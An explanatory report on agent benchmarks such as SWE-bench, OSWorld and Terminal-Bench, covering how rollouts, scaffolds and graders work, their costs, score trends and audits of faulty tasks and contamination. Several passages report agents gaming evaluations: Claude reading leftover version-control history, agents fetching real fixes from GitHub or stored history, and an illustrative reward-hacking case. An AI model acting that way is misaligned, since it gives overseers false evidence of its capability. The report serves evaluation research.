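# Benchmarks for AI agents in code repositories, web browsers and operating systems, and why they are costly to run

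## What these benchmarks are and how a run works

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed collection of computer tasks, each with working software to do it in and a program that checks the result. A language model works in a code repository, a set of websites or a whole desktop for anywhere from a few steps to several hundred. The checking program then inspects the state of the software. The best-known examples are SWE-bench for repositories, WebArena for websites and OSWorld for desktops. Researchers use them to compare models, and AI developers train models in environments of the same design.

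The older kind of test has far fewer parts. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses it as a running example. A program puts each question and its four possible answers into a short template, sends the text to the model, and extracts the chosen letter from the reply with a text-matching rule. The model gets a point if the letter matches the answer key. Each question takes one prompt and one reply, and the speed or memory of the machine running the test does not affect the score.

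SWE-bench began close to that format. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave models a bug report and some files that a search program had selected, and asked for a finished code change in a single reply. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, and Claude 3 Opus, which was added to their tables later, resolved 3.79%. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let a model look around the repository, edit files, run the tests and try again, and it resolved 12.5%. Nearly everyone has since run the benchmark as this kind of loop.

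### One rollout from start to finish

In a small invented task, a web shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 dollars or more, but customers who spend exactly 50 dollars still pay for shipping. The cause is one line of code that checks whether the order total is greater than 50, when it should check whether the total is greater than or equal to 50. The agent gets only the complaint, with no hint about the line.

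A benchmark run uses two programs besides the model, a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold lets the model act by sending it observations, carrying out the actions it writes, and choosing what to keep when the conversation grows too long. The model and the scaffold together are called an agent, which is also how *Messier* (2026) formally defines the term. The harness is separate from the agent and runs the benchmark. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the harness starts the environments, launches the agents, logs their actions and verifies the final state.

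For the shop task, the harness first starts a container, which is an isolated set of processes and files. The files come from an image, a stored file system that already holds the shop's code and the libraries it needs. The container starts quickly because it shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Some benchmarks instead need a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which isolates the agent better but takes longer to start.

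The next step is to set up the initial state. The repository must be at the version just before someone fixed the bug, and the agent must not have access to the test that will decide the outcome. Setting up a desktop takes more work. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each task a configuration file that specifies which saved state of the virtual machine to use, which files to download, which programs to open and how to arrange the windows. Programs are already open when the agent starts because people often want help in the middle of a job. Storing a full saved state for each task would have taken gigabytes per task.

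The loop begins when the scaffold sends the model the complaint and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the word "shipping" across the code. The scaffold runs the command in the container and adds the output to the conversation as the next observation. Each round of command and output is one step. In later steps the model might open the checkout file, change the comparison and run the shop's existing tests.

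Xie and colleagues write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting with incomplete information. It has a set of states $S$, observations $O$, actions $A$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to the state

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

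and returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees a screenshot or the output of a command, and never the whole state: the shop's database may hold an odd order that no command has yet brought up. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only at the last step.

One step can contain several actions, so step counts aren't always comparable. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, ran Claude Opus 4.7 under two settings. When the model could batch several tool calls into one step, it averaged 597 calls in 161 steps per task and fully completed 18.2% of the tasks. With one call per step, it averaged 318 calls in 318 steps and fully completed 13.9%, a difference of four or five tasks out of 108.

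The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches the step limit. The original OSWorld experiments allowed 15 steps, and *OSWorld 2.0* allows 500. OSWorld agents can also declare a task impossible, and they earn the reward if they are right.

The evaluator then places an order of exactly 50 dollars in the shop, checks that shipping is free, and reruns the older tests to see whether anything else broke. It can do this in the container where the agent worked, or it can apply the agent's code change to a clean copy of the repository and test that. *AgentCompass* (2026), a general-purpose evaluation system, supports both. With a clean copy, stray files and altered settings from the agent's session can't affect the tests. The agent's closing message usually doesn't affect the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it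 has booked a flight, and the evaluator checks whether the reservation is in the database.

Finally, the harness deletes the container and starts the next attempt from the same image. Skipping this reset can inflate scores. Anthropic found that in some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading version-control history left over from earlier attempts. The trajectory, an ordered record of every observation and action, is kept after the reset. A complete attempt, from the first observation until the agent stops, is called a rollout.

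Other writers use different terms. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold, while Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness". "Trial" usually means a rollout, "transcript" means a trajectory, and "grader" and "verifier" mean an evaluator.

### Three kinds of environment

The shop's problem could take other forms. If the threshold were a setting, the agent could log in to the shop's administration site through a browser and change it. If the owner kept the shipping rates in a spreadsheet, the agent would have to open it, correct a cell and save the file. The loop is the same each time, but the observations, the actions and the final check differ. The web entries below follow *WebArena* (2023), for which Zhou, Xu and colleagues built working copies of several kinds of website. The accessibility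 tree in two of the rows is a structured text list of the elements on a page or screen, such as a button with its label.

| Environment | What the agent sees | What it can do | What the evaluator checks | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository (SWE-bench) | The issue text, files, output of commands | Run commands, edit files | Whether the repository's tests pass after the change | A container |
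| Websites (WebArena) | The address, open tabs, and the page as HTML, screenshot or accessibility tree | Click, type, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address | The agent's answer, or the content of pages and site databases | Containers that host the sites, plus a browser |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | A screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree | Move and click the mouse, type, press key combinations | Files, settings and program state, through a script for each task | A virtual machine |

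The categories overlap more than the table suggests. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 self-hosted websites for its desktop tasks. Although the benchmark is about operating graphical programs, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort on it went into code, programming interfaces and files.

### What a score belongs to

Leaderboards tend to list a score next to a model's name, but changing the scaffold, the budget or the environment can also change the score.

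Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Smaller models can be even more sensitive to the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested OpenAI models with two scaffolds, a bare command line and OpenAI's own Codex. Switching from the command line to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7% and that of GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest version, from 37.4% to 52.1%. This reduced the larger model's lead from 13 points to less than 3.

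There is good evidence that many such gaps are smaller than they look. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used scaffolds. They also reran the same pairings with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had mostly not done. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as a plain rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. No scaffold led consistently across models.

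In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The deficit coincided with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). With a scaffold that shortened old tool output and intervened when work stalled, the number of tasks fully solved rose from 43 to 72 of 169. Scaffolds seem to matter most when something constrains the model, and otherwise to change scores by a few points. This doesn't explain every result, since OpenCode also led a minimal scaffold by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, and Liu and Han's rerun showed the same pattern.

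Budgets can matter more. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved agents' performance on software tasks by about 25%. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. But a larger budget doesn't always help. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

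Scores also depend on the environment, including how much memory the agent has. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between containers with strict resource limits and containers with none, for the same model and scaffold. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need fewer resources. Network access can distort scores much more. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen rollouts fetched the real fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut the connection.

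In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Its main graph now leaves out the older results. A reader who compared old scores with new ones would mistake part of the upgrade's effect for progress in the models.

### Measuring a model and training one

The same environments are also used to train models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and each attempt earns a numerical reward. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely.

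An agent benchmark can also be used for reinforcement learning, since the model can act in its environment and the evaluator's score can serve as the reward. Suppose a training program launches sixteen rollouts of a shopping task and five pass. It keeps all sixteen trajectories with their scores and updates the model to make what it did in the five more likely. It then moves on to other tasks, using the updated model for later rollouts. When the benchmark is used as a test, the model stays the same and the useful result is its average score across tasks.

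Builders of these environments planned early on to use them for training as well as testing. Xie and colleagues designed OSWorld to run many virtual machines in parallel for both purposes. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the SWE-bench format to seven programming languages, came with 1,632 tasks for testing and a separate 4,723 for reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use and recovery from errors as skills that developers increasingly train into models through reinforcement learning. Jimenez and colleagues instead used the 19,000 training examples in the original SWE-bench release to teach a model to imitate human programmers' code changes.

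Those examples came from 37 repositories that do not appear in the test. The separation matters because a model trained on the shop task may remember which line to change. The presence of test tasks or their solutions in training data is called contamination, and it makes a score useless as a measure of how the model handles new work.

A faulty evaluator also does more harm in training than in testing. Suppose the evaluator for the shop task checks only for an order of exactly 50 dollars, and an agent passes by deleting the shipping charge for everyone. In a test, this produces one wrong score, but in training the evaluator rewards the deletion each time it occurs, which teaches the model to repeat it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score without doing the task as intended.

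Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on trajectories from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower with another. Before this training, the models' scores varied far less between scaffolds.

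## How SWE-bench turns a code change into a scored task

To write the shop task from scratch, someone would have to build the shop, plant the bug and write the tests. Jimenez and colleagues found a less laborious source of tasks in the history of real software projects. When programmers fix a bug in a well-maintained open-source project, they usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. SWE-bench restores the project to its state just before such a fix, gives the model the bug report, and runs the programmers' test on the code after the model has changed it.

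### From pull request to task

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs and request features there as "issues". To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib.

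SWE-bench first selected merged pull requests that named an issue they resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24") and changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates. For each candidate, a script installed the old version of the project, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the programmer's fix and ran them again. A candidate became a task if everything installed and at least one test went from failing to passing. This produced 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests originally collected.

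The script also removed tasks whose tests relied on names an agent couldn't know. Suppose a programmer fixes the shop by adding a function called `free_shipping_applies`, and the new tests call that function by name. An agent that has read only the complaint can't guess the name, so it fails even if its fix works. Tests like this produce recognisable errors on the old code, and Jimenez and colleagues dropped the tasks where those errors appeared. This probably excluded many feature requests, since new features tend to come with new names.

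SWE-bench splits each surviving pull request into two patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the "gold patch" contains the remaining changes and serves as the reference solution. The agent receives neither patch, only the old code and the text of the issue, without any comments written after the programmer started on the fix, since those might give the solution away.

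The median task has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference solution changes about 15 lines, usually in one function. A model therefore has to find the code that needs changing, but this was not the main obstacle for early models. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the real fix had edited, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Cutting those files down to the lines around the edit raised it only to 5.9%.

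### The success rule

Let $C$ be the old codebase, $T$ the test patch and $\delta$ the gold patch. The script's two runs sort the tests by how they behave before and after the real fix, and two of the resulting sets matter for scoring:

$$F = \{t : t \text{ fails on } C+T \text{ and passes on } C+T+\delta\}$$

$$P = \{t : t \text{ passes on } C+T \text{ and on } C+T+\delta\}$$

The tests in $F$, called fail-to-pass tests, check whether the agent resolved the issue. The pass-to-pass tests in $P$ check whether it broke anything that used to work. The median task has one test in $F$ and 51 in $P$. For an agent's patch $\hat\delta$, the result is

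$$r(\hat\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every } t \in F \cup P \text{ passes on } C+T+\hat\delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the benchmark score is the average of $r$ over all tasks. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. The harness ignores tests that failed even with the real fix in place.

A patch also scores 0 if it can't be applied to the code. In the original single-reply format, models had to write the patch file themselves, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches applied, some of them after an automatic repair. Agents avoid this problem because they edit the files directly, and a program then generates the patch from the final state of the code.

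SWE-bench gives no partial credit. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older test scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing. This hardly mattered for the first models tested, because most of their unsuccessful patches did not make any fail-to-pass test pass.

### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that builds documentation from the comments in source code. Its Napoleon extension reads comments with section headings such as "Parameters" and "Other Parameters". In the issue behind task `sphinx-8713`, a user reported that "Other Parameters" came out in the wrong format when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The user included the source code that seemed to be at fault and an example that reproduced the problem.

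The real fix made the function for "Other Parameters" check the setting first, as the function for "Parameters" already did. Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained on other programmers' fixes. They used the easier format, which includes the file that needs editing. The input was 1,558 lines (20,882 tokens) long, and the model could reply only once.

SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version always formatted the section as if the setting were on. One of the tests builds the documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. The texts differed, so the test failed and the harness marked the task as unresolved.

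This patch would probably have satisfied the user who filed the report, while changing the output for everyone who kept the setting off. SWE-Llama had no way to run code, whereas an agent could have built the documentation with the setting on and off and noticed the mistake before submitting.

### Why every task has its own image

The oldest tasks come from software that is more than ten years old. A Django task from 2015 needs Python 3.5 and libraries from the same period, and won't run on a machine set up for a current version of Django. Two tasks from the same project can also need different libraries if the project changed between them. In the first version of SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues prepared one Python environment by hand for each release of each project. In June 2024 they moved the whole harness to Docker, a program for building and running containers.

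Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, each of which records the changes that one build instruction made to the file system. If two images share their lower layers, the disk holds those layers once. The SWE-bench harness builds its images in three stages, which Epoch AI traced for one task, `django-13371`:

| Stage | What it adds for `django-13371` | How widely tasks share it |
|---|---|---|
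| Base image | Ubuntu Linux and a tool for installing different Python versions | Every task |
| Environment image | Python 3.6 and a long list of libraries | 12 such images serve all 850 Django tasks |
| Instance image | The Django repository, reset to the commit just before the fix | This task only |

A running container adds a thin writable layer on top of the stack. When the agent modifies a file, a full copy goes into this layer and the image underneath never changes, according to an engineering post by the software company LogicStar. The next attempt can therefore start from the same files.

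According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, a machine that scores patches needs at least 120 GB of free disk space and should have at least 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. By default, the harness keeps the base and environment images, which take up about 100 GB, and rebuilds the instance images during the run. Keeping every image is faster but takes about 2,000 GB. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends 6 parallel workers on an 8-core machine and 12 on a 16-core machine, because more workers compete for the processor and can slow the run. With 12 workers, scoring 300 tasks takes about 30 minutes, or 15 if all the images are already on disk. These times cover only testing the finished patches and exclude the time agents take to produce them.

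The 2,000 GB figure is too high. Epoch AI counted each shared layer once and got 684 GiB for the original images (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). It then cut this to 67 GiB by rearranging the build. In the Django example, the repository's version history made up 291 MB of the 330 MB instance layer, and nearly every Django task stored its own copy. Moving the history to the environment image reduced the instance layer to 40 MB per task. With the smaller images, Epoch AI ran agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory.

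That speed also required high rate limits from the models' providers. A second drawback of the stored history is that it can contain the real fix, which the Center for AI Safety later found agents looking up.

### How agents work on the code

In 2024 Yang and colleagues argued that the command line suits people better than language models. A plain search can return many lines of irrelevant text, and a command that edits a file may print nothing to confirm what changed. Their scaffold, SWE-agent, adds a small set of commands designed for models. A search returns at most 50 matches and prompts the model for a narrower query if there are more. The file viewer displays 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines, rejects changes that would introduce a syntax error, and displays the result. To save space, the scaffold shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line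 each.

Yang and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task subset. The complete scaffold resolved 18.0% of the tasks, and the same model with a plain shell resolved 11.0%. The score fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 15.0% when only the command's syntax check was removed. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. With a search tool that presented matches one by one, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no special search tool, and the model tended to page through all the matches. Three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

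The agent usually began a rollout by writing a script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the relevant code. From about the fifth step on, it mostly alternated between editing a file and running it. More than half of the rollouts on the full benchmark included at least one edit that failed the syntax check.

The newer mini-SWE-agent drops nearly all of this machinery. Its only tool is the Bash command line, and its core loop is about 100 lines of code, according to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). The agent edits files with ordinary shell commands.

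SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms, and say they do not tune it to raise scores. They warn that results from mini-SWE-agent's first and second versions may not be comparable, because the first extracted commands from the model's text, while the second uses the structured tool calls that recent models produce. The success of such a bare scaffold is consistent with Liu and Han's finding that swapping scaffolds now changes few outcomes. In 2024, by contrast, SWE-agent's special commands accounted for more than a third of its score.

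Attempts in 2024 were short. SWE-agent's successful attempts took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Each attempt had a $4 budget. Since most successes came early, Yang and colleagues suspected a larger budget would help little. That was a reasonable guess for GPT-4 Turbo, but AISI's results with larger token limits suggest it no longer holds.

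Step limits have grown since. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allowed 50 turns on a harder set of tasks. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that can run mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, has a default limit of 250 steps, with 60 seconds for each command. Many rollouts end well before these limits.

### The variants

The original recipe has produced a family of test sets. The main ones differ in how much people have checked the tasks, in programming language, and in the size of the change:

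| Test set | Tasks | Languages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Python | The original set |
| Lite | 300 | Python | Cheaper runs on self-contained bug fixes |
| Verified | 500 | Python | Tasks that people have checked for clarity and fair tests |
| Multilingual | 300 | Nine, including C, Java and Rust | Repositories outside Python |
| Pro (public part) | 731 | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript | Larger changes across several files |

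Another set, SWE-bench Multimodal, has issues that include screenshots or design mock-ups, so the model must interpret images as well as text. Its tests are private.

Verified, which came out in August 2024, has been the most widely quoted. The SWE-bench team and OpenAI had three people judge each candidate task on whether the issue was clear, whether the tests were fair and whether the task was solvable. This removed more than two thirds of the candidates, according to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

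The remaining tasks are mostly small. The annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although it isn't known how well the engineers knew the code.

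Brand and Denain also note that the tasks are narrowly selected. Bug fixes make up 87% of them, and nearly half come from Django. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so models could easily have seen the fixes in training.

SWE-bench Multilingual uses the same task format as the original SWE-bench but covers other programming languages. *Multi-SWE-bench* does the same on a larger scale. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, gives 42 source repositories for Multilingual, compared with 12 for the original. Having more repositories makes it harder to score well by knowing one project.

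SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, departs furthest from the original. Deng and colleagues excluded every task with a trivial fix, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. In Verified, by contrast, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

- The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories.
- The held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 others. Scale keeps it private, so that it can check later whether developers have fitted their models to the public tasks.
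- The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from start-ups.

For the open-source parts, Deng and colleagues chose projects whose licences require anyone who redistributes the code to share their changes on the same terms. They expect AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but the licences can at most deter them, since the code is still on the public internet.

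In Pro, Deng and colleagues keep tasks whose tests call new functions and tell the agent which names the tests expect. They also add a written list of requirements, which they derive partly from the tests. This lets them include new features and restructured code, which are rare in Verified.

The larger projects need more computing resources. The Center for AI Safety ran the 731 public tasks using images totalling 2.3 TB, and gave each task 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes. The images average about 3 GB per task, around fifty times the average for Epoch AI's compressed Verified images, though the gap would be smaller if the 2.3 TB total counts shared layers more than once.

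### What a passing patch leaves open

A SWE-bench score is the share of tasks in which the agent's patch passes tests hidden from the agent. A patch can pass without fixing the bug properly, because the harness runs only the test files that the original programmer added or changed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues in which some passing patches broke other tests in the same project.

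The tests also don't measure code quality, so it doesn't affect the score. Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 patches by hand and found that the models solved only the immediate problem, with little regard for the project's style, and often rewrote things that the codebase or a library already provided. The human fixes often improved the surrounding code too, which prevents later bugs. No maintainer reviews the patch, asks for changes or rejects it, as would happen in a real project.

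Unclear requirements are harder to include in a benchmark. Programmers spend a good part of their day working out what is wanted, and they can ask when a request is vague. A benchmark can't fairly fail an agent for choosing one of two reasonable readings, so SWE-bench Verified leaves out vague issues and SWE-bench Pro fills in the missing details. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Pro therefore tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification, not whether it can resolve ambiguity.

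### Terminal-Bench: any job at a command line

The SWE-bench method requires a repository with a record of fixes and tests, but much of the work people do at a command line leaves no such record. For example, the shop's owner might want a nightly backup of the order database. That task has no old bug to restore, and its result isn't a code patch.

Terminal-Bench covers jobs of this kind. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container with the starting files, and tests that inspect the container after the agent stops. For the backup, a test could trigger the job, delete an order and try to restore it. The agent could use a scheduled script, the database's own backup tool or a program it wrote itself, because the tests check only the final state. Allowing this freedom means someone has to write the instruction, environment and tests for every task, whereas a merged pull request already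 supplies most of them.

The tasks have changed from version to version. TechInformed reported a score of 59.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 2.0 in late 2025. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 88.0% on version 2.1, according to a table of developers' results from R&D World (2026). Version 3.0 tests whether models can complete business workflows. The best score in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was 43.5%, by Claude Opus 5. This score is lower because the tasks are harder.

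### How scores rose from 2023 to 2026

The same caution applies to SWE-bench, where developers have moved from one test set to the next as scores approached the maximum. The figures from 2023 to 2025 in the table below are historical and a poor guide to current models.

| Test set | Date | Model | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2023 | Claude 2, single reply | 1.96% |
| Original | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | 12.5% |
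| Verified | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Verified | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| Pro, public | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% |
| Pro, public | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% |
| Pro, public | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% |

Scores jumped between 2024 and late 2025, when VentureBeat reported the figure for Opus 4.5, partly because of the move to Verified, which left out the unclear and unfair tasks. Most of the jump must still be real progress, because scores on Verified alone have risen from 33% for GPT-4o with a good scaffold to above 95%, which leaves almost no room to tell models apart.

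OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, also put the top models at around 23% at first, but Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Measured from that score, the rise is 37 points instead of 57, which is still fast.

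In 2025, models scored much lower on the private commercial code than on the public tasks. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company codebases. Familiarity with the public repositories could also explain some of it, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores. The other variants also leave more room for improvement than Verified. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, 87.3% on Multilingual and 59.0% on Multimodal.

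The highest scores, including the 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, come from developers who test their own models with scaffolds of their choice. The software company Morph cites that figure from a list of vendors' scores by llm-stats. Scale's own leaderboard runs every model in the same standard scaffold, and its best result in mid-September 2026 was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The two lists rank different models, so the scaffold can't account for the whole gap. Pro may be losing its place as the standard test. Morph found no Pro score for GPT-6 Astra when that model came out in September, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

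## What audits found in the repository benchmarks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI, which had helped select the tasks in 2024, examined whether the models or the tasks were at fault. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it concluded that the tasks were, because many of the tasks that models failed had faulty tests and models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, it audited Pro and withdrew that recommendation.

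### The hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. OpenAI found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

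The 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found among the 138 it audited make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Faulty tasks were bound to be more common among the 138 than in the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 kept failing, and a test that rejects correct work can cause repeated failures. The other 362 tasks probably contain few such tests, because o3 passed them reliably. They could still contain tests that accept bad work, which an audit of failures can't reveal.

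In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests require a detail of the programmer's solution. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. Its example is from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue behind task `pylint-4551`, a user asked for the diagrams to include type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so if an agent produces correct diagrams using a function with any other name, the test file crashes before it checks any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for such names missed this task, and so did the people who reviewed it for Verified.

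Another 26 tasks have what OpenAI calls wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For example, task `sympy-18199` comes from a pull request that fixed three problems with one function in a mathematics library. The agent sees only the issue about the third problem, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the third problem and failed on the other two. The remaining 7 tasks have miscellaneous faults.

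### Fixes that models remember

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 has since reached 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 of them. A reader raised this objection in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in April 2026, when two Claude models had already scored above 83.6%. OpenAI's main explanation for such scores is contamination, but some of the tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought, and a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires.

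OpenAI first noticed the contamination when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. Contamination is therefore hard to prevent, because a developer who removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would still leave the answers in the projects' own documentation and later code.

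OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. For each task, it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the issue, the tests and the real fix, and 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much specific detail each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

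All three models could reproduce the real fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and returned details of both the issue and the fix.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen these particular tasks or their solutions. It doesn't show how much memorization raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. Persistent questioning may also draw out details that would not come up while a model is fixing a bug.

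Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), tried to measure the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of this gap may be because common exercises also tend to be easier.

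OpenAI and Anthropic now acknowledge this issue in their announcements, though both still published the affected scores. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended Pro in February because its test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The later audit examined whether the tasks themselves were sound.

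The audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways.

One review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. It used agents built on Codex that could open each task's repository, run its tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. This access matters because an instruction that seems vague alone may be clear to someone who has read the surrounding code. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.

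In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed every flagged task. They judged each one from the instructions, the tests and the real fix before looking at the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. It is a share of all the public tasks, so it is best compared with Verified's 16%, not the 59.4%. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI screened all of Pro's public tasks but only the hardest part of Verified, and any broken Pro tasks the filter missed would raise Pro's total.

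OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions don't give. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
- Underspecified instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so incomplete work can pass.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

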